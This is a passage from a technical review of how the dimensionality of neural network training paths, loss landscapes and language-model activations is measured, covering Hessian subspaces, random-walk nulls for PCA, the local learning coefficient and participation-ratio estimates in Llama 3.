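The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along them. In a classifier with k categories, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in those k steep directions. This share started small and soon rose close to 1 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and two convolutional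 networks trained on CIFAR-10. When they relabelled the ten MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained, so the number depends on the task, not just the images.

For a wider range of networks they used a proxy that takes less compute, the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and the product Hg, where H is the Hessian. The cosine averaged between 0.86 and 0.99. If the loss is flat outside the steep directions, Hg lies entirely within them, and the gradient's share there is at least the square of the cosine, which is 74% for the lowest average and 98% for the highest. The steep subspace changed little after about 100 steps, while the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors kept drifting.

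Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, found evidence that a ten-category classifier learns mainly outside the steep subspace of roughly ten dimensions. They trained networks until the gradient lined up with that subspace, then kept only the part of each update inside it. The loss stopped falling. When they instead removed that part and kept the small remainder, training went as well as with ordinary SGD. Training was far from finished at the switch; one convolutional network had reached only 53% accuracy on its training images.

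Their two-weight example shows how this can happen:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

The loss 500x² + 0.5y² forms a long valley, steep in x and nearly flat in y. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length points across the valley, yet 91% of the remaining loss comes from y. Noise keeps pushing the weights across the valley, and most of each step corrects for earlier pushes. When Song and colleagues removed the noise by using the full training set, the gradient no longer aligned with the steep directions, at least with small learning rates.

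Whether a step lowers the expected loss also depends on the learning rate. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives one limit on the rate for steps in the steep subspace and another for steps outside it. Between the two limits, only one kind of step lowers the expected loss. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained to satisfy physical equations, and ranks the Hessian's eigenvectors by their share of the gradient instead of by curvature. This finds the smallest set of eigenvectors that holds a chosen share of the gradient, but with small batches that share may still be mostly noise.

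### Training in a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured how many directions training needs, which may be fewer than it uses. They froze a network's D random starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, froze that as well, and trained only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one.

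| Task | Network | Weights, D | Directions needed, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST with shuffled labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | More than 500,000 |
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |

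For ordinary MNIST, 0.4% of the directions were enough. Across 20 fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the number of directions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33.

A random slice can work because good solutions are plentiful. In three dimensions, a random line almost always hits a given plane, while two random lines almost always miss each other. More generally, a random flat slice of d dimensions meets a flat solution set of s dimensions once d + s reaches D, the total number of weights. The smallest slice that works has D − s dimensions, which is the number of independent conditions the weights must satisfy. In one toy problem of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 1,000 weights fall into ten groups, each with a required sum, so the smallest slice that works has ten dimensions.

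D − s, called the "intrinsic dimension" of the problem, is a codimension, the number of dimensions the solution set lacks. This differs from the intrinsic dimension of a manifold, the sense used so far. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) turns the idea into a general definition. Ordinary training could move through many more dimensions than it needs. The measured value also depends on the 90% threshold, because matching a well-tuned network exactly sometimes took nearly all D directions.

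The count depends on both the network and the data. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way left the fully connected network at 750 but raised LeNet from 290 to 1,400, since LeNet relies on neighbouring pixels being related. With shuffled labels, the fully connected network needed about 3.8 trained numbers per memorised label. This is an even clearer sign of memorisation than the rise in activation dimension that Ansuini and colleagues found. But measuring the count takes many training runs and access to the training data, which an outside auditor of a large model is unlikely to have.

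Training does not work in every small subspace of the weights. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measures how a small change in the starting weights alters the final ones. Restricting training to about 750 directions in which such changes grow, or to about 1,000 in which they shrink, did little harm. SGD made no progress in the remaining directions, where changes pass through training almost unaltered. A random subspace presumably works because it partly overlaps each kind of direction.

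In some networks, the starting point determines much of the subspace that the weights move through during training. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) proves that a two-layer network has a fixed subspace in which the first layer's weights can change only a limited amount at each step. This subspace depends only on that layer's starting weights and first gradient. In experiments on deeper networks, most of each layer's learning happened in a small subspace that also depended on the starting weights.

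### What a random walk looks like

A more direct approach is to save the weights at many checkpoints and apply PCA to them. Two or three components usually hold most of the variance, but this alone isn't good evidence of a low-dimensional path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a path with no structure gives a similar result.

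Suppose a point takes n independent random steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. The steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the walk really does spread into n dimensions. Yet for a long walk, the k-th principal component holds this share of the variance:

ρₖ = 6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%. The participation ratio follows from two standard sums:

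PR = (Σ 1/k²)² / (Σ 1/k⁴) = (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5

The effective rank is about 5.1. Neither number depends on the length of the walk, so walks of 1,500 and 150,000 steps both appear to use a handful of dimensions.

This happens because a position is the sum of all the steps before it. The steps contain slow and fast variation in equal measure, but when they are added up, the fast variation mostly cancels and the slow variation accumulates. A wave with k half-cycles therefore has an amplitude proportional to 1/k and a variance proportional to 1/k². The walk's position along component k traces a cosine with k half-cycles. If u runs from 0 to π during the walk, the first component follows cos u and the second follows cos 2u, which equals 2cos²u − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Since a random walk produces this bend, the bend alone is not evidence that training changed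 course there.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights as it trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible. The variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with strong drift, a consistent push in one direction. Drift increases the variance of the first component and leaves the others nearly unchanged, so it lowers the participation ratio below 2.5. A ratio of 1.5 may mean only that the weights kept moving in roughly the same direction.

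A simple linear classifier behaved more like a random walk in a bowl, where the pull towards the bottom grows with distance. If the bowl is steeper in some directions, the walk soon stops spreading along those but can keep spreading along the flatter ones, which come to dominate PCA. In noisy training, the gradient points mostly along the steep directions, so the small subspace that contains it could overlap little with the small subspace that contains the path.

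### Waves in smooth recordings

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they apply PCA to time series. In a 2023 paper, Shinn showed that PCA can produce oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, compare PCA to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow waves and drops fast ones. The waves reflect the smoothness of the data and can appear even if the brain produced no rhythm. They add that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, can also find them where none exist.

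*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through an example with shifted signals. Let every neuron follow the same bell-shaped response z(t), with its own strength aᵢ. The activity then has exactly one dimension. But researchers often pool neurons from different sessions, and an animal doesn't respond at exactly the same moment each time. If neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ, its activity is approximately

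yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

A second component appears, shaped like the slope of the bell, which goes up and then down. For a Gaussian bell with a standard deviation of 200 ms and shifts with a standard deviation of 50 ms, this second component has about 3% of the first component's variance. The next term of the approximation gives a third component with one more swing. These extra components appear even though the population carried only one signal and nothing in the brain oscillated.

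Researchers can guard against such artefacts by comparing their data with a null model, a simulation that has the suspect property but none of the structure they hope to find. For a training path, the obvious null is a random walk with the same number of checkpoints and step sizes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse versions with drift, momentum, a pull towards a minimum and shrinking steps, all of which occur in real training. Researchers can also make a null from the run itself by randomly flipping the signs of the updates, which preserves their sizes but removes any consistent direction. To remove turning points while preserving the total movement, they can shuffle the order of the updates.

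For smooth recordings, a suitable null model simulates each neuron as an independent random signal with the recorded correlation time. For neurons pooled from several sessions, the simulated neurons share one response with realistic delays. If the same waves appear in the simulation, they aren't evidence of a neural rhythm. A match doesn't rule out real structure, since a network could pass through stages of learning while its weights trace a parabola.

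Analysing the updates instead of the positions also helps. The steps of a random walk are independent, so their participation ratio is close to the number of steps, not 2.5. Momentum lowers this ratio by making each update resemble the previous one. With a momentum of 0.9, the ratio is about a tenth of the number of steps.

### Short summaries of long runs

These nulls help in judging recent results on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that the first two to six principal components of the weight path were enough to rebuild trained networks with at least 95% of their accuracy. This held for all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. Reaching 99% took 5 to 16 components in the smaller models, and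 more than 30 in some other cases.

The small numbers are less surprising given that, by the random-walk formula, two components recover 76% of the squared distance between the walk's last point and its mean, and six recover 91%. Unlike a variance count, though, the accuracy test shows that the discarded part of the path was hardly needed for the task.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) uses random matrix theory to try to separate signal from noise in a training path, based on how strong a direction must be to stand out from random variation. This is a better criterion than a fixed share of variance. Related work by the same group reports that the spectrum of a training path gives early warning of grokking. It also reports that a strong low-dimensional drift appears with the optimiser AdamW but not with SGD, so a low dimension may reflect the choice of optimiser.

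*Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) embeds a whole training path in very few dimensions, using methods borrowed from the study of networks that change over time, such as networks of contacts. It applies these methods to the transition to chaos, where tiny differences between two runs grow instead of dying out.

### Networks as points in the space of predictions

Weights are hard to compare between networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its predictions, and networks with different architectures don't share a weight space. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions instead. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten categories, so a network's predictions consist of 50,000 probability distributions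 with nine free numbers each. Any classifier for these images can therefore be represented as a point in the same 450,000-dimensional space.

They measured distances with the Bhattacharyya distance. If two networks give category c the probabilities p and q, it is

d = average over images of −ln Σ √(pq)

where the sum runs over the categories. Identical predictions have a distance of 0. A network that gives every category 10% is −ln √0.1, or 1.15, from the correct labels. The logarithm stops the distance from saturating. If two networks have an overlap Σ √(pq) of 0.99 on every image, their overlap on all 50,000 images together is 0.99 to the power 50,000, which is practically zero, just as it would be for networks that disagree wildly. The average of the logarithms is a sensible 0.01.

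Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations, including fully connected networks, several kinds of convolutional network, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also varied the optimiser, batch size, learning rate, weight decay, image augmentation and random starting weights. They saved each run at about 70 points, which gave 151,407 models, and analysed these with a relative of PCA that works from the table of pairwise distances between models. Three dimensions explained 76% of what they call the stress, and 50 explained 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, with 792 models, three dimensions explained 84%.

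Explained stress is one minus the square root of the share of the squared eigenvalues that the chosen dimensions miss, so it is not a share of variance. A single random walk would score 92% in three dimensions, so 76% would be unremarkable for one network. The result is interesting because the same three dimensions fit thousands of networks. If each network had followed its own random walk, each would have needed its own directions, and three dimensions would have explained almost nothing.

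When Mao and colleagues pooled the weight paths of networks with the same configuration but different random starts, the variance explained by the top few components fell roughly in proportion to the number of starts. The networks' weights followed unrelated paths, even though their predictions followed similar ones.

Some of the similarity is inevitable, because nearly all the runs begin near equal probabilities and the successful ones end near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues could reproduce much of the layout from four points: equal probabilities, the correct labels, and two averages of models from early and late in training. But the paths also deviated in similar ways from the shortest route between equal probabilities and the correct labels, on which every image would improve at the same rate. This is probably because the networks all learned the easy images first and the confusing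 ones last.

The researchers compared whole paths by matching models that had made equal progress along the shortest route. Architecture affected the paths most, followed by the optimiser and batch size, while weight decay and augmentation made little difference. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one, but faster, and networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path. Predictions on test images differed more between architectures, and three dimensions explained 63% of the stress. Networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

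This is one of the more practical ideas for auditing a training run, since it needs only predictions. Predictions on just 50 images were enough to reproduce most of the distances between models. An auditor could track a new run and check whether it leaves the path of comparable runs, although leaving it wouldn't prove there was a fault. More than half of the networks that left the path while their error was still at chance level eventually fitted the training set perfectly. The check would also miss a fault that affects only unusual inputs if the chosen images included no such inputs.

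Researchers still dispute why the common path has so few dimensions. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that the cause is the task, not a lack of flexibility in the networks. In linear regression, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along the i-th principal axis of the inputs by 1 − ηλᵢ, where η is the learning rate and λᵢ the variance along that axis. Take three axes for which ηλᵢ is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. After 100 steps, the remaining errors are 0.003%, 37% and 90% of their initial values. The first error is almost gone, the second is still shrinking and the third has barely changed, so the model's path turns through only a few directions at a time.

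The spectrum of the inputs can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data that varied equally in all directions, and ten dimensions still explained 87% of the stress. They suspect the shared starting point contributes too, because the top few dimensions explained less when networks began from several different sets of predictions.

### The dimension of a basin

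The loss surface has an effective dimension of its own, which depends on how much room there is around a solution. Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above it. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced as a measure of a network's complexity in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. In a bowl with d curved directions, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so each direction allows a width of about √ε. The volume is then proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. A flat direction adds nothing to λ. If the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance, the width is about ε^(1/4), and the direction adds ¼. A minimum with one quadratic, one quartic and one flat direction therefore has λ = ¾, the same as one and a half quadratic directions.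 The Hessian's rank there is only one, because the second derivative is zero in both the quartic and the flat direction.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues let the weights jitter at random around the solution, with a spring-like pull to keep them close, and measure how far the loss rises on average. The loss rises a lot in a tightly curved basin. For an ordinary bowl, the average rise, suitably scaled, is ½ per curved direction, which gives d/2 again.

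The coefficient could also explain why learning happens in stages. In Bayesian inference, where a model is a probability distribution over weight settings, the distribution settles in the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples and L the loss per example. A simple solution with a small λ wins when data are scarce. A more accurate but more complex one wins later, because its advantage in loss grows with n and its penalty only with ln n. If its loss is lower by 0.001 and its λ higher by 10, it takes over at about 117,000 examples.

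Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ at many checkpoints and divided training into five stages at the points where the curve levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then longer common sequences. Over the next two stages it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. A smaller transformer that learned linear regression also passed through stages, though Hessian statistics didn't show clear boundaries between them. Training with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

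The match between λ and behaviour is promising but not yet a strong test, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model after drawing the stage boundaries, and not every stage had a clear counterpart. They also applied the estimate throughout ordinary training, while the theory concerns Bayesian inference at a minimum of the loss. Finally, λ is a single number for the whole network. An auditor can use it to choose which checkpoints to examine more closely, but finding the induction circuit required separate measurements of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens.

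Computation time is another obstacle, since the random jittering can take many passes through the data to settle. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure that needs only a few samples and works far from a minimum. The measure is the volume of nearby weight settings that leave the network's predictions almost unchanged, so it doesn't depend on the loss.

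*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. The theory predicts that training moves in steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that λ rises at each step.

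## Llama 3: measuring dimension when every unit is visible and none has a place

A neuroscientist who records a neuron usually knows roughly where it is, and sometimes its cell type, but the units in a layer of a language model have no location. Unit 1,700 is no nearer to unit 1,701 than to unit 3, and someone could renumber them all without losing anything. The most common manifold methods don't rely on anatomy, as a short proof shows, so the lack of location doesn't rule them out.

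### Reordering, rotating and rescaling

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how much language models' answers resemble one another, gives the participation ratio in a form that needs no principal axes:

PR = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

Here C is the covariance matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace of C is the total variance, and the trace of C² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in C. For example, if two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the total variance is 10 and the squared entries add up to 25 + 25 + 16 + 16 = 82, so the participation ratio is 10²/82, or about 1.22. The variances along the principal axes, 9 and 1, give the same result because they also add up to 10 and their squares add up to 82.

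Reordering the units moves the entries of C around without changing them, so both traces stay the same. A rotation Q turns C into QCQᵀ, which changes the entries but not the trace, since tr(QCQᵀ) = tr(CQᵀQ) = tr C, and the same holds for C². The effective rank depends only on the variances along the principal axes, so it doesn't change either. TwoNN uses only distances between points, which reordering and rotation preserve.

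Some other methods do depend on the choice of axes. Parallel analysis shuffles each unit's values separately across the inputs, which removes the correlations between units, and then counts the principal axes whose variance is larger than in the shuffled data. For the two neurons above, shuffling gives variances of about 5 and 5, so the method counts the axis with a variance of 9. If we rotate the activity so that each unit lies along one principal axis, the units have variances of 9 and 1 and no correlation. Shuffling then has no correlation to remove, so the count drops to zero.

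Such a rotation can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. If the next layer computes Wx from the activations x, rotating x to Qx and replacing W with WQᵀ gives the same output. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) therefore tests whether a measurement is valid by checking whether it stays the same under such changes, and applies this test to parallel analysis. A nonlinear function applied to each unit separately rules out most rotations, but never a reordering of the units.

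The participation ratio fails a similar test. If we multiply the second neuron's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the output stays the same, but the participation ratio drops from 1.22 to 1.01. If an auditor finds that two models have different participation ratios, the difference may come from the scales of their units.

### What anatomy still provides

Anatomy helps neuroscientists interpret and use a measurement of dimension. If activity in motor cortex has ten dimensions, they can compare that with other regions, ask which cell types produce it, and decide where to place an electrode or a stimulator. A language model has a different structure. Its layers have a known order, and each layer contains separate attention heads and adds its results to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream.

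| | Brain recording | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Units observed | A small and uneven sample | All of them |
| Landmarks | Region, depth, cell type | Layer, attention head, token position |
| Connections | Mostly unknown | Every weight, exactly |
| The same input twice | Different responses | The same response, apart from rounding |
| Limit on the number of inputs | Recording time and the animal's patience | Computing time |
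| Interventions | Stimulation, drugs, lesions | Any change to any activation or weight |

These landmarks can separate functions much as brain regions do. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, the probes' accuracy was about 60 to 90% on the residual stream, but only 20 to 40% on the output of the attention heads.

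Measuring anything in the right-hand column of the table requires access to the weights, so someone who can only exchange text with a closed model can't measure any of it.

### Why small samples give low numbers

A neuroscientist samples both neurons and stimuli, while someone studying a language model can record every unit but only some of the possible texts. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out how much sampling units and sampling inputs each lower the participation ratio.

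For patterns of equal length, as in the calculation for the reaching monkeys, the participation ratio is one divided by their average squared cosine. With P inputs, one pair in every P consists of an input and itself, whose cosine is 1, and this adds about 1/P to the average. With Q units, even unrelated patterns have small accidental cosines, which add about 1/Q. The result is

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

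With 200 inputs, 100 units and a true value of 50, the sum is 0.005 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.035, and the estimate is about 29. Using 400 inputs would raise it only to 31, and unlimited inputs only to 33, because there are still only 100 units. Chun and colleagues compare this to electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest one has the most effect on the total. Without the 1/Q term, the formula is nearly the same as the one Amin used for mouse visual cortex.

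The formula holds when all three numbers are large, the inputs are similar in size to one another, and so are the units. When a few inputs produce much longer patterns than the rest, a smaller effective number of inputs must replace P, and the estimate falls further.

The remedy is to leave out the self-pairs, as a coin example shows. If a fair coin scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, its long-run average score is 0, and so is the square of that average. Suppose we estimate this square from two tosses. Squaring the average of the two scores gives 1, 0, 0 or 1 across the four equally likely outcomes, or 0.5 on average. The error comes from multiplying each score by itself. Multiplying the first score by the second instead gives 1, −1, −1 or 1, which correctly averages 0.

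Chun and colleagues do the same with activations. Let x(i, a) be the activation of unit a for input i. Leaving aside the subtraction of means, the corrected participation ratio is

average of x(i, a)² x(j, b)² / average of x(i, a) x(j, a) x(i, b) x(j, b)

where both averages run only over pairs of different inputs, i ≠ j, and different units, a ≠ b. The numerator and the denominator are each correct on average. Their ratio keeps a small bias, usually far smaller than the one removed. Subtracting the means requires products of up to four different inputs, so the method needs at least four.

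For noisy brain recordings, the researchers borrow the idea behind Stringer and colleagues' cross-validated PCA. Whenever they multiply two responses from the same unit, they take the responses from separate showings of the stimuli, so that independent noise cancels. Slow drift that affects both showings doesn't cancel. This step is unnecessary for a language model, because the same input gives the same activations each time.

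The correction assumes that the inputs are a random sample of the inputs of interest. Chun and colleagues note that electrodes tend to pick up neurons from particular depths of the cortex, and their method allows weights to compensate if the imbalance is known. An auditor's prompts can be unrepresentative in the same way. The method can use 500 ordinary questions to estimate the dimension for unlimited ordinary questions, but not for a rare kind of request that the sample doesn't contain.

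### Tests with a known answer

Estimators are easiest to judge on artificial data, where the true dimension is known. Chun and colleagues generated data with a true dimension of 50, and their method recovered that value across a wide range of sample sizes. Based on their settings, noise made up only about 0.4% of the variance, so this was mainly a test of sampling.

Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) ran harsher tests in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*. They drew a few independent signals, six in most tests, from firing rates in a monkey's motor cortex and mixed them at random into 96 simulated channels. They could then make the result nonlinear with an exponential function, add noise or withhold data.

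Without bending or noise, all six methods that Altan and colleagues tried gave estimates of about six dimensions. With strong bending, TwoNN remained accurate, but the errors of the linear methods, including the participation ratio, reached more than 400%, which means estimates above 30. Altan and colleagues count these high values as errors because they wanted the intrinsic dimension, but 30 could be a correct embedding dimension.

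Multiplying each channel by a random factor between 1 and 10 lowered most of the estimates but hardly affected TwoNN. Rescaling changes distances but not the number of coordinates needed to describe the data, just as stretching a sheet leaves it two-dimensional.

Noise caused much larger errors. With noise of only 1% of the signal's power, TwoNN estimated the dimension of the bent data as roughly 18 instead of 6. Altan and colleagues reduced the problem with a pair of neural networks. Each network compresses half of the channels, and training pushes the two compressed versions to agree, which keeps shared signals and discards noise private to single channels. After this denoising, the estimate with 20% noise was still about twice the true value.

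Every method failed when the true dimension was above about 20. For bent data, estimates based on neighbours stopped rising once the true dimension reached about 13. As a rule of thumb, one older method of this kind needs about 10^(d/2) samples to measure d dimensions, which is 1,000 for six dimensions and ten billion for twenty.

Unlike the noise problem, this one also affects language models, so a modest TwoNN estimate may be far too low. Altan and colleagues suggest checking the estimate by compressing the data nonlinearly to that number of dimensions and measuring how much variance remains. If little remains, they would report only the linear estimate, as an upper bound.

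### Llama 3 in nine languages

Chun and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3, a language model whose weights Meta has released. They used 483 sentences in each of nine languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish, Kazakh and Greek. For each layer and language, the activations at the last token of each sentence gave 483 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. They estimated the dimension for each language separately and averaged the results.

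They then discarded sentences at random to see which estimates stayed stable. Correcting only for the sampling of units was no better than making no correction, as expected when all 4,096 units are present. Correcting only for the sampling of sentences worked as well as the full method.

With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low in every layer. It still showed the overall shape of the profile across layers, but the corrected estimate showed finer differences. The formula explains why these differences disappear:

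| True value | Uncorrected estimate, 48 sentences | Uncorrected estimate, 483 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 45 |
| 100 | 32 | 81 |
| 200 | 38 | 137 |

These values were calculated rather than measured in Llama 3. With 48 sentences, a fourfold difference between two layers appears as a 1.6-fold difference. An audit that compared a suspect model with a healthy one on a few dozen prompts could easily miss a large difference. Because of this bias, *Intention Collapse* (2026), which measures language models' activity just before they answer, checks its participation ratios against TwoNN.

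Nobody knows the true dimension of Llama 3's activity, so the main evidence that the correction works there is that the corrected estimate barely changed as sentences were added, while the uncorrected one kept changing. This is decent evidence, but a stable estimate can still reflect an odd choice of tokens, such as the last token of each written sentence, which is usually a full stop.

The dimension rose towards the middle of the network and then fell, as it did in image classifiers. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* cites a similar high-dimensional phase in the middle layers of several model families. Yet in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in many models, including Llama 3. The middle layers of these models were so compressed that one axis held nearly everything.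 The results probably differ mainly because that study included the first token.

### Tokens with huge activations

Many language models put a special marker at the start of every text. In the middle layers, the vector for this marker can grow to hundreds or thousands of times the length of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that this forces a low dimension, whatever the other tokens do. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest axis then holds at least this share of the total:

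M / (M + R)

If a text has 100 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 100 while each of the others has length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 99. The share is at least 99%, so the participation ratio is at most 1.02. The full theorem adds a term for how closely the other tokens' vectors align with the first, but that term made little difference in practice.

To confirm the cause, the researchers changed the first layer of Llama 3 8B so that its feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, added nothing to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy of the variance shares stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 on their scale instead of dropping to 0.02.

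Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a stage in which the model compresses information. The intervention shows that the huge vector causes the low entropy, but it is weaker evidence that the model compresses the content of the other tokens. Leaving the first token out of the calculation also raises the entropy, without changing anything in the model.

Subtracting the mean, or centring, doesn't solve this. In the example with 100 tokens, the first token still accounts for about 99% of the variance after centring, because it is much farther from the mean than the other tokens are. Centring does help when every point contains the same large vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the huge vector keeps nearly the same direction and size across different inputs and later layers. Centring would therefore remove almost all of that vector from a dataset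 made up of only the first token from each of 1,000 texts.

Centring can change the result greatly even without huge activations. Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 1 along each of 50 axes, and its mean lies at a distance of 50 from the origin. The participation ratio is 50 with centring and 1.04 without. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its data because the mean direction would otherwise dominate the spectrum.

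Token choice may also explain some striking differences between models. Li and Subramani collected activations at particular words in English sentences and counted the principal axes needed to capture 90% of the variance. They also trained linear probes to classify each word's inflection into one of eight categories, such as plural or past tense.

| Model | Units | Axes, first layer | Axes, middle layer | Axes, last layer | Probe accuracy, middle layer |
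|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 | 97.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | 95.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 97.4% |

By this count, Pythia's middle layer has one dimension and Llama's has 2,051, but the probes decode inflection equally well from both. The information in Pythia's middle layer lies in directions that hold less than a tenth of the variance, so it clearly doesn't fit on one axis.

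Li and Subramani found that the collapse occurs alongside extreme activations, which reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a huge activation on the first token in Llama 3. That activation probably falls on Llama's start marker, which never appears among the sampled words. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* notes that Qwen3 4B has no dedicated start marker. If Qwen2.5 also lacks one, its huge activation falls on the first real word, which is sometimes in the sample. The gap between 1 and 2,051 may therefore reflect how the models mark the start of a text more than how they represent language.

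### Units with huge activations

The extreme values are also concentrated in a few units. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an activation as "massive" if its size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. The study found that such activations stay in the same units at a fixed size, whatever the text. In Google's Gemma 3, they can exceed about 65,500, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that this produced infinite values. Even one infinite value makes a covariance matrix useless.

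A single large unit can also distort comparisons between directions. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in four languages. In two Gemma 3 models, single units greatly inflated the similarity between the languages, so the researchers set those units to zero before comparing. For example, if two directions share a value of 100 in one unit and are orthogonal in the remaining units, with a length of 10 there, their cosine is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. Without the shared unit, it is 0.

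Over ordinary tokens, the concentration is often milder. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) randomly sampled 2,048 token activations for each model and found that the unit with the most variance held 1 to 17% of the total, with an average of about 9%. The study calls this moderate, but it still limits the participation ratio. If one unit holds a share s of the variance, the ratio can't exceed 1/s², even in a layer with thousands of units. That limit is about 123 when the share is 9% and 35 when it is 17%.

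As a check, the study recalculated its measures after clipping the five most variable units at three standard deviations from their means. Clipping limits rare spikes but hardly affects a unit that varies widely all the time. Dividing every unit by its standard deviation would give all units equal weight, but it would also amplify those that barely vary and may not matter. No scaling method is neutral, so a reported dimension means little unless the researchers also say which tokens they used and how they centred and scaled the data.

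TwoNN has the opposite weakness, because very short vectors can distort it. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) examined the tables that store a starting vector for each token. In eight of eleven cases, removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the TwoNN estimate by 22 to 86%. Short vectors crowd together near the origin, so a longer vector can have two of them as its nearest neighbours, at almost equal distances. The ratio of these distances is then close to 1, which produces a high dimension estimate. If the ratio were typically 1.01, the estimate would be about 100.

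Even after careful preprocessing, variance may not be the right thing to measure. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) counted the directions language models need to keep working. Every model tested, up to Qwen2.5 7B, needed 70 to 90% of its width to stay within 5% of its normal behaviour, however concentrated the variance was.

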